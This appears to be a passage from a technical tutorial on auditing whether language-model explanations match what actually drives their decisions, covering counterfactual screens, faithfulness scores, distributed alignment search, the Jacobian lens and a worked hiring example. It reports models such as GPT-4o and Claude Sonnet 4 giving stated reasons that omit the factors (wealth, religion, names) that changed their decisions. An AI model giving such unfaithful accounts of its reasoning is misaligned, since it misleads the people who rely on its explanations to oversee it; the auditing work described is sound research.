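These rates are much lower than the hint experiments might suggest, but they aren't directly comparable, because the hint studies count only cases where a hint changed the answer, whereas this table counts every pair of questions. Some of the contradictions may also have a more innocent explanation, since reversing a question may lead the model to recall different facts. This could account for about half of the unfaithful pairs in the median model, where 52 percent involved changed facts and no change of argument. In 18 percent, the model changed only its argument,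 which different recall can't explain.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) applied the screen to hiring, loans and university admissions, and automated the choice of factors. A language model reads 30 inputs and proposes factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, it writes two versions of many inputs, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes or weakens it. The factor counts as an unmentioned bias if it changes significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other and the tested model cites it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed.

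Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the pairs where its decision changed.

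An effect this small reveals little about any one applicant. The model gave only one response to each version, so some decisions would have changed by chance. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of pairs. In the hiring task, the same method detected preferences of about 3 to 5 points for women and for names associated with Black applicants. It also showed that QwQ-32B favoured applicants with better Spanish, which earlier manual studies had not tested. Across all three tasks, about a third of the biases had 95 percent confidence intervals that included zero, so an auditor should repeat the test before relying on any one result.

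Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start from strange behaviour in real conversations and look for its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Its explanation gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an investigating model renamed the inputs `a` and `b`. A complete investigation runs 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars.

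### Measuring agreement across several factors

Matton and colleagues propose a score for decisions with several causes. For each factor in a question (a "concept"), they measure how much it affects the answer and how often explanations present it as a reason.

The first number is the causal effect. Another language model rewrites the question with the concept changed or removed, and the researchers compare the tested model's answers before and after. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they move apart:

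D = Σ P_new(y) × ln(P_new(y) / P_old(y)), summed over the possible answers y.

Suppose the screening model rejects a résumé 90 percent of the time. If adding experience lowers this to 50 percent, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If changing the name lowers it only to 80 percent, the divergence is about 0.04. When a concept can be changed in several ways, its causal effect is the average divergence over all of them.

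The second number, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of explanations for both the original and changed questions that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. It is close to 1 when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter, and negative when they mostly cite the ones that don't.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a library bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and the rich man was double-checking the oven temperature. The question was who is "generally incompetent", with "undetermined" as a possible answer. GPT-4o produced these values:

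| Concept | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly mattered, and never cited their wealth, which mattered most. The correlation between the two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they reduce noise by combining the evidence from each question with evidence from the others.

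GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question and said that the situation was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. They infer that the mention of social status had triggered safety training, which the explanations did not acknowledge. When they swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was rich, GPT-4o became more likely to choose him. The explanations did not mention this bias either.

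Across 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different. Scores for single questions are even less certain. On the bake sale question, all three causal effects for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.03, which leaves almost no variation to correlate. The score of 0.45 for that question therefore depends heavily on the other questions, and its uncertainty range runs from −0.18 to 1.00. For an audit, the two columns of numbers are more useful than the score, because an auditor can use them to identify which factor the explanations omit.

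### Training models to pass the screen

A test that can score explanations can also be used to train a model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for mentioning insertions that changed its answer and for leaving out those that did not. Some insertions were random words, usually adverbs such as "secretly", and others were suggestions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

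The measure of success was the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The insertion changed the answer in half of the test cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would score zero. If explanations also mention the insertion about half the time, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one, so agreement in 80 percent of cases would give 0.6.

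Before training, scores were near zero. On random words, reinforcement learning raised them to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B, two small open models. A simpler kind of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They scored 0.537 and 0.552 on this, but their explanations still failed to mention the insertions that mattered. For the suggestions, the paper gives the same scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training. This may be a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

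The gains carried over to new datasets but only weakly to a different kind of insertion. After training on random words, Llama3.1-8B scored 0.178 on suggestions. Training on suggestions did not help with random words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. A developer could therefore train a model to disclose the influences used in training, and the model might still omit others.

The reward is also flawed because the researchers recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and didn't update those records as training changed the model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from changes in the model's decisions rather than better disclosure. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, so an auditor has less to check.

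More varied training data may help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether particular edits to an input would change their own behaviour, using edits from investigations of real conversations. The models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which the training had not included. But results were weaker and mixed when models were trained to give open-ended explanations, which include stated reasons.

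### What a changed input can't settle

An edit, like an exchange, can change more than one factor at once. A new name may alter the applicant's apparent sex, ethnic group, age and social class. Karvonen and colleagues use a language model to filter out such edits, as do Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues. These filters make mistakes. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

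The auditor can reduce this problem by making several edits that share only the factor of interest. In the programming example, renaming the inputs `a` and `b` removed the suggestion of a range, but it also removed any meaning from the names. The mistake was still rare with `multiplier` and `offset`, which are meaningful but do not suggest a range, and it came back with `upper` and `lower`, which do. For the screening model, the auditor could use many names for each group and, in a separate test, change only the pronouns.

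Like exchanges, the screen can't rule out factors that nobody thought to vary. Using a model to propose factors widens the search, as the finding about Spanish shows, but a model that reads 30 résumés can still miss a factor that appears in few of them. It can also miss combinations, such as a career break that counts against women but not men.

Tools that read activations do not seem to fill this gap yet. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour, and gave it one of three tools that describe activations in words or split them into features. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the edited factor and the behaviour, but the output of the tool that writes free descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits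 that changed the behaviour. The comparison excluded methods that intervene on activations, because these could come close to running the experiment itself.

Even a clean edit with a large effect does not identify the internal variable responsible. Suppose that changing the name turns "reject" into "advance", but the model explained the rejection by citing too little experience. The model may have represented the applicant's sex and used it directly to decide. Or the name may have lowered the model's estimate of the applicant's experience, which then led to the rejection. In the second case, the explanation correctly describes the last step but omits the name's effect on the estimate. Both accounts predict the same result when the auditor changes the name.

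An interchange intervention can test whether the new name changed the decision by lowering the model's estimate of experience or because the model used the applicant's sex directly. The auditor copies only the information about experience from the run with the new name into the run with the original name. The decision should change in the first case and stay the same in the second. To run this test, the auditor first has to find where the model represents experience.

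## Finding the subspace that carries a reason

The screening model's activations mix information about an applicant's experience with information about their name, schooling and the wording of the résumé. To swap only the information about experience, an auditor has to find the directions in the activations that carry it.

### The exchange as a formula

Suppose the auditor has already found the subspace. The exchange is then a single calculation:

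h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the activations of the base run and the source run at the same layer and matching token positions. Their difference contains everything that distinguishes the two applicants at that location. The projection P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. Adding the result to h_base replaces the base run's values inside the subspace with the source's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the subspace is the whole activation space, the formula copies the source activation.

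For a single direction r of length 1, P multiplies r by the dot product of r with the difference. Take the activations (2, 7) and (5, 1) again, but suppose that experience lies along r = (0.6, 0.8), which mixes both numbers. The difference is (3, −6), and its dot product with r is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 6 = −3. The projection is therefore (−1.8, −2.4), and adding it to the base gives the new activation, (0.2, 4.6). Both numbers have changed, but the activation has moved only along r, where its value went from the base's 6.8 to the source's 3.8. Its value along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still −2.6.

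If there are several directions, the auditor writes them as the columns of a matrix R, and P becomes RRᵀ. Multiplying an activation by Rᵀ gives one value per direction, and multiplying those values by R turns them back into an activation. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) compares the operation to changing one variable in a computer program while leaving the others alone.

### Learning the directions from exchanges

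*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from random directions, runs exchanges, and adjusts the directions until the exchanges produce the outputs that a high-level causal model predicts.

The auditor begins by building pairs of inputs, and a pair helps only if rival hypotheses predict different outputs for it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with multiple-choice questions in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. A model might store the right answer's position in the list or the letter beside that answer. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base question, beside D, and first in the source question, beside A. Exchanging the position should produce "A", the first letter in the base list. Exchanging the letter should also produce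 "A", so this pair can't distinguish the two variables. If the source list uses the letters R to U instead, exchanging the position should still produce "A", but exchanging the letter should produce "R".

For the screening model, the auditor needs applicants whose experience varies independently of their name, age and résumé length. The causal model then predicts the output for each pair of applicants. If the base applicant has too little experience and the source applicant has enough, it predicts "advance". If both have too little and only their names differ, it predicts that the decision will stay "reject". The auditor should include many pairs that differ only in name, because these pairs penalise a subspace that carries the name along with the experience.

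Training changes only the directions, not the language model's weights. For each pair, the auditor runs the exchange with the current directions and measures the probability the model gives to the predicted output. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to raise that probability, while keeping them perpendicular to each other and of length 1. Researchers call this learning a rotation because it amounts to turning the axes of the activation until a few of them line up with the variable.

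The auditor also has to choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions, and the simplest way is to train a separate subspace for each combination. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of directions during training. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the source's value to copy. Training gradually pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, leaving a definite subspace.

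Estimates of how many directions a variable needs vary widely. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Boundless DAS selected roughly 200 to 400 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions (5 to 10 percent) for each variable. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used ordinary DAS to look for the difference between correct and incorrect answers in five models. The exchanges worked best with one to five directions, and in four of the models they worked less well with 32. These studies concern different variables, so both could be right. But a subspace with hundreds of dimensions can hold far more information that the auditor did not mean to exchange, so a smaller one is preferable if it works equally well.

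Finally, the auditor fixes the subspace and measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. These pairs must not be used in training or to choose the layer, position and dimension, because when many combinations are tried, one is likely to succeed by chance. They should also include names, jobs and wording that did not appear in training. Even then, a high score could come from a hidden pathway, because exchanges can produce activations unlike those the model normally reaches, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses.

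### Simpler ways to choose a direction

An auditor can also find a direction without training on exchanges. The easiest method is to average the activations for applicants with enough experience and subtract the average for those with too little. This difference of means needs few examples and no search. The auditor doesn't fit it to the outputs the hypothesis predicts, so a successful exchange along it is less likely to be an artifact of fitting. However, it captures everything that differs between the two groups on average. If experienced applicants are older and write longer résumés, age and length will be part of the direction. The auditor can reduce this problem by using pairs of résumés that differ only in experience.

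A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is trained without a hypothesis about experience, so an auditor can reuse the same features for many questions and may notice a relevant feature that nobody had thought to look for. However, the features may not match the variable in the stated reason.

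Mueller and colleagues compared several of these approaches on two variables: the position of the right answer in school-level science questions, and whether to carry a 1 when adding two-digit numbers. For example, replacing the carry variable in 17 + 25 with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. For every method except DAS, they trained a mask that selected the most useful features. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

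| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | Carry, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Individual numbers in the activation | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Directions of greatest variation | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

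DAS did best in three of the four columns, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features were no better than the individual numbers in the activation. The carry results are also relevant to the school method that Claude 3.5 Haiku described. Even at the best layer, the most successful method produced the predicted sum in only 65 percent of exchanges for Llama-3.1-8B and 44 percent for Gemma-2-2B. If either model claimed to carry the 1, these results would be weak support at most, but they would not refute the claim, since the search may have missed the right location.

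### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is another way to find directions, based on the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. For each layer, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how a small change to the activation would alter the final layer's activations at the same position and later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J. The lens vector for token t is v_t = Jᵀu_t, where u_t is the vector that the model uses to score the token at the end. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that v_t is the direction that raises the token's score fastest, for small changes and on average across contexts.

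To replace one concept with another, the researchers work out how much of each concept's lens vector the activation contains and swap the two amounts. Suppose the activation contains 8 units of the vector for "spider" and 1 unit of the vector for "ant". The swap subtracts 7 units of "spider" and adds 7 of "ant". As a formula:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two lens vectors, c holds their amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. The new values come from the same run rather than a source run, so this is not strictly an interchange intervention. An auditor therefore doesn't need a second input, but does need a token that names each concept.

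The researchers gave Claude models prompts with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. Swapping the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps made the predicted answer the most likely one in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

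These swaps might have worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8". The researchers tested this by swapping the answers' vectors directly. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers, which suggests the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

Swaps were less reliable when tested on several functions of the same concept, such as a country's capital, language and continent. Replacing "France" with "China" changed all three answers to China's. But across 16 such functions, covering countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps made the predicted answer the most likely one. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

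Another experiment shows why an auditor should not rely on the lens alone. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question that followed. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. To continue the text, the model used information about the language that reached the output by a route the swap did not affect.

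A screening model could work the same way. Swapping "experienced" for "inexperienced" might change its description of the applicant without changing its decision, even if the decision depends on experience. The basic lens also covers only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, which excludes "too little experience for this job".

An auditor can still use the lens to judge a difference of means. For 90 prompts with an unstated step, the researchers computed such a vector for the intermediate concept and split it into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original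 values. Most of the difference of means therefore contributed little to the answer, at least on questions like these.

Other researchers have had mixed results with the lens. In a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduces some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much older and smaller model.

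DAS is the most direct of these methods for a specific stated reason because it optimises the effect that the auditor wants to test. But this also means it may find directions that produce the effect without carrying the variable. An auditor can check the result with a difference of means or a lens swap. If a direction found without any exchanges has a similar effect on the same decisions, the DAS result is less likely to be due to fitting.

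### The price-tagging game

In 2023, Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS to compare several accounts of how a model makes a particular decision. Their model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, is now far behind current ones, but the experiment's design is still useful for testing stated reasons. They gave Alpaca an item's price and told it to say yes if the price was between two given amounts and no otherwise. It answered 85 percent of these questions correctly.

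The researchers wrote four causal models that all give the game's correct answers, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish them. For each model, they trained a rotation to find a subspace that carries its intermediate variable. The table compares the highest accuracy they found with the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Causal model | What the model would store | Random rotation | Best trained result |
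|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the range, to compare with the price | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The whole range, as one variable | 0.60 | 0.72 |

One pair of runs shows how the predictions differ. Suppose the base range is $3.00 to $8.00 and the price is $2.00, so the answer is "no". In the source run, the range is $5.00 to $9.00 and the price is $6.00. If Alpaca stores whether the price is above the lower limit, the exchange changes the result of that check from "no" to "yes". Alpaca should then answer "yes", because $2.00 is below the base's upper limit. If Alpaca stores the mid-point, the exchange inserts $7.00. The base price is $5.00 away from that,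 more than half the width of the base range, so the answer should stay "no". The answer should also stay "no" if Alpaca stores the whole range, because $2.00 is not between $5.00 and $9.00.

The auditor can also check that the exchange doesn't just copy the source's answer by using a source price of $9.50. The source's answer is then "no", but the price is above the lower limit, so the left-boundary model still predicts that the base answer will change to "yes".

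The random-rotation scores matter because the four models have different starting points. Training raised the scores of the two boundary models by about 0.40 and 0.36, but those of the mid-point and bracket models by only 0.10 and 0.12. The two boundary models are compatible, since the first describes one of the two checks in the second. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second scored slightly lower because aligning two variables at once is harder.

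Wu and colleagues did not prompt Alpaca to explain its decisions. Their results would support the explanation that it compared the price with each limit, and would count against the explanation that it measured the distance from the middle of the range. An auditor could test the screening model's stated reason in the same way, by training one subspace on the predictions of that reason and another on those of the suspected reason, then comparing how far each improves on its own baseline.

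The comparison has two weaknesses. Apart from one control position, the researchers searched only from the first digit of the price onward, but Alpaca read the range before the price and could have stored the mid-point or the range at an earlier position. Those two variables may also be harder to find because they can take many values, whereas each boundary check is either true or false. The result is strong evidence that Alpaca represents the boundary checks, but weaker evidence that it represents nothing else.

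The boundary result held up well under changed conditions. A subspace trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 reached an accuracy of 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51 without retraining. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the best accuracy only slightly, to 0.83. The subspace therefore carried more than a tendency to say "yes". In the top layers at the last position, however, the subspace stopped working with the new answer words, presumably because those layers had already begun to prepare the output.

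### How flexible a mapping can be

Wu and colleagues also ran their method on an untrained network with the same design, which could not play the game. The method still reached 69 percent accuracy at one position, barely more than the 66 percent available from always giving the most common answer. Its accuracy fell to zero when they changed the task as described above, so the high score was accidental. But the rotation contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and a search with that much freedom might fit a hypothesis to a network that works differently.

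The problem becomes much worse if the mapping can be more than a rotation. In a more general version of DAS, the auditor applies any reversible function to the activation, exchanges some of the resulting coordinates and then reverses the function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on this function, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

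1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output is reachable from some activation.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

The screening model shows how such an alignment could arise. Suppose the model decides only from names, but its decisions happen to match an experience rule on every résumé in the audit. Each résumé produces a different activation, so a complicated enough function can work like a lookup table, identifying the résumé from its activation and setting the first coordinate of the output to "enough" or "too little" experience. The auditor exchanges that coordinate between résumés and reverses the function. Some activation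 leads to each decision, so the reversed function can return one that produces the decision the experience rule predicts. Every exchange would then succeed, although the model never used experience.

The theorem shows only that such a function exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could learn one. They gave Pythia language models sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. Using reversible neural networks as mappings, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, the most complex mapping had almost perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear mapping, such as the rotation in DAS,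 came close to perfect accuracy only when the model had finished training.

The complex mappings failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training data. This suggests that the mappings had memorised details of the training sentences, and that an auditor can detect some bad mappings by testing them on new kinds of input. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a mapping will generalise.

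Restricting the mapping to rotations avoids the theorem, but it assumes the model stores the variable in a linear subspace. If the model stores it in some other form, DAS may miss it. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear mappings when there is reason to believe the variable is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed way to do so. Sutter and colleagues suspect their results favour linear mappings but say they cannot formally justify this. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network on the task, which suggests that the mapping may have learned part of the task.

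Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They even allow that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever such a mapping exists, because the mapping would let someone control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect those predictions to hold, but a mapping that follows how the network encodes information might.

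Later parts of a network can easily read information stored in a linear form, which partly justifies using linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, but they leave the question open because small recurrent networks do use such representations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether these methods found information that rotations miss or benefited from the extra freedom that Sutter and colleagues warn about.

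A linear mapping also needs controls. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used DAS with a linear subspace and reported only how far its results exceeded those of random subspaces and a simpler form of replacement. It then tested predictions that training had not optimised for. One subspace affected what the model reported and another affected its reasoning, with little overlap. A subspace trained on one type of context also worked on another. For the screening model, an auditor could train the experience subspace on applications for nursing jobs and test it on those for accounting jobs. If it fails, the original result may have depended on details of the nursing applications.

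### When a subspace steers decisions but means something else

A linear subspace can pass all of these tests and still carry something other than the variable the auditor had in mind. In the original DAS study, a small network learned to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal", and one of its subspaces matched the entailment variable perfectly. But that subspace could be broken down into parts that represented the identities of the individual words. A subspace for whether two objects were the same also had a perfect score but did not break down into representations of the objects, so the scores could not reveal this difference.

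*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 study, found a more serious mismatch. Three language models judged whether arithmetic statements were correct, and the researchers used DAS to look for a subspace that represented the truth. They found one that could steer the models from wrong judgments to right ones. But a subspace that merely controlled the answer could have the same effect, because with only two possible answers, reversing a wrong judgment always makes it right. The steering result therefore doesn't by itself show that the models represented the truth and sometimes failed to use it.

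The researchers then trained two probes on the subspace and tested them on new problems. A probe for the model's own prediction was always right, while a probe for whether the statement was actually correct did no better than chance. The subspace therefore represented what the model was about to answer. Having the models write out their reasoning first improved their judgments, but through a route that bypassed the subspace.

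Ordinary test pairs can easily hide a mistake like this. When a model judges every statement correctly, its prediction always matches the truth, so no exchange between those statements can distinguish the two. Researchers often make this more likely by removing examples the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues do so on all their tasks because their causal models describe how the model reaches correct answers. The errors are worth keeping for an audit because they are the cases where the model's prediction differs from the truth.

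The same mistake could happen with the experience subspace. Most applicants with enough experience get "advance" and most without it get "reject", so DAS might find a subspace that encodes the decision rather than experience. Exchanging it would change almost every decision as predicted, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that experience caused the rejections.

To check this, the auditor lists what else the subspace might carry and collects cases where experience and those alternatives diverge. To separate experience from the decision, the auditor can use experienced applicants whom the model rejects because they lack a required licence, and inexperienced applicants whom it advances for jobs that need no experience. The auditor then measures the value in the subspace for these applicants. If it follows their experience, the auditor can keep the interpretation, but if it follows the decisions,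 the subspace carries the decision or something close to it. Long résumés that describe little work can similarly separate experience from résumé length.

Reading off the values is still a form of probing, so the auditor should also run exchanges in which the candidate meanings predict different decisions. For example, a trainee scheme might accept only people with little experience. The base applicant has little experience and applies to the scheme, while the source applicant has plenty and applies for an ordinary job. The model advances both. If the subspace carries experience, the exchange should change the base decision to "reject". If it carries the decision, the base decision should stay "advance", because the source decision was also "advance". Before running the exchange, the auditor should edit the résumé itself to confirm that the model follows the scheme's rule.

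Another option is to remove the part of the subspace that feeds directly into the output words. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) did this for arithmetic. Subspaces learned from exchanges overlapped strongly with the directions a model uses to score digits, in one case about 42 times as much as random subspaces did. The researchers split each 22-dimensional subspace into nine dimensions that contained all of this overlap and 13 that contained none. The 13 still reflected the relationships between numbers, so the subspace held information beyond the next digit to write.

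An auditor could similarly remove the directions that directly affect the model's scores for "advance" and "reject", then repeat the exchange with the rest of the subspace. If the decisions no longer change, the original effect probably came from those directions. If they still change, the result is less conclusive, because an early layer can represent a decision in directions that only later layers convert into words. The trainee-scheme exchange is still informative in that case, because it tests what the subspace represents, whether or not it overlaps with the directions for the output words.

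## Running the exchange on the decision and on the explanation

Suppose the auditor has found one subspace that carries an applicant's experience and another that carries what the name suggests about their sex or ethnic group. The main test runs three exchanges on each rejected applicant:

- The experience exchange copies the experience subspace from an applicant with enough experience.
- The name exchange copies the name subspace from an applicant whose name suggests a different group.
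- The control exchange copies a random subspace with the same number of directions, scaled to change the activation by about as much.

After each exchange, the model decides again and explains its decision. The auditor keeps the substituted values in place while the model writes the explanation, because each new token can depend on the activations at the résumé's positions. Otherwise the explanation would come from a different internal state than the decision did. The auditor also repeats each run with the original "reject" fixed in the text, as in the earlier test for a shared cause.

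The auditor then counts how many decisions changed and how often the explanations cite each factor. The second count depends on the classifier that labels the explanations, so the auditor should use the same classifier for all three exchanges and hide from it which exchange produced each explanation.

In the table below, "yes" means that an exchange changed clearly more decisions than the control did.

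| Does exchanging experience change decisions? | Does exchanging the name change decisions? | What the explanations do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | With "reject" fixed, they cite too little experience less often after the experience exchange. | The evidence supports the stated reason over this one rival and suggests that it is grounded. |
| Yes | No | They cite too little experience whatever the auditor exchanges. | The reason is accurate, but nothing shows that it is grounded. |
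| Yes | Yes | They cite only experience. | The reason is incomplete. |
| No | Yes | They cite only experience. | The reason is unfaithful for these applicants, if the exchange really changed the experience the model represented. |
| Yes or no | Yes | They mention the name. | The model discloses the name's influence. |
| No | No | They change with the experience exchange. | The subspace affects the explanation, but the test has not linked it to the decision. |
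| No | No | They stay the same. | There is no verdict, because the auditor may have missed the relevant part of the model. |

If the control changes nearly as many decisions as the other exchanges do, the auditor can't reach any of these verdicts. A "yes" is also valid only if the exchange worked through a pathway the model normally uses, which the auditor has to check separately.

### A worked example

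This example uses invented numbers. The auditor runs each exchange on the same 200 rejected applicants, giving 200 base-source pairs per exchange.

| Exchange | Decisions changed | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 62 of 200 | 31% | 25 to 38% |
| Experience | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3 to 10% |
| Control | 8 of 200 | 4% | 2 to 8% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual approximation when a rate is close to zero. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n pairs, the auditor can calculate an approximate interval for their difference:

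(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The share of decisions that changed was 27 percentage points higher with the name exchange than with the control (interval 20 to 34). With the experience exchange, it was 2 points higher than with the control (interval −2 to 6).

This formula assumes the sets of runs are independent, but the same applicants appear in each. McNemar's test accounts for this pairing and uses only the applicants whose decision changed under one exchange and not the other. Suppose 9 applicants changed only under the experience exchange, 5 changed only under the control, and 3 changed under both. If the two exchanges were equally likely to change a decision, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur about 42 percent of the time, so the data are not good evidence that the experience exchange did more than the control.

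The claim that the name did not affect the decision has failed. But the auditor can't attribute all 62 changes to the name, because the control changed 8 decisions without targeting the name. The rate also applies only to applicants like those in the sample. If the auditor chose borderline cases, the rate would probably be lower among all rejected applicants.

The result for experience needs two more checks. First, the auditor can ask the model how experienced the applicant is while the exchange is in place. If the answer doesn't change, the exchange may not have altered the model's representation of experience. Second, the auditor can add experience to the résumé itself. If this changes 40 percent of decisions but the exchange changes only 6 percent, the subspace has missed most of the effect of experience.

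Only 2 explanations mention the name, both after the name exchange had changed the decision. That is 3 percent of the explanations for the 62 changed decisions, with an interval from 1 to 11 percent. Even at 11 percent, about nine in ten would leave out the information the auditor exchanged. If the two checks on experience also hold, "too little experience" is an unfaithful reason for these applicants.

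### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Experiments on real models have found similar omissions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns. An instruction not to discriminate kept bias close to zero in simple prompts, but bias appeared when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture.

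Adding details from Meta widened the gap between interview rates in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap the study highlights was 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. These models are now well behind the best ones, but their sensitivity to context is still a reason for an auditor to run the exchanges with the employer's actual prompt, since the models might show no bias to explain with a shorter one.

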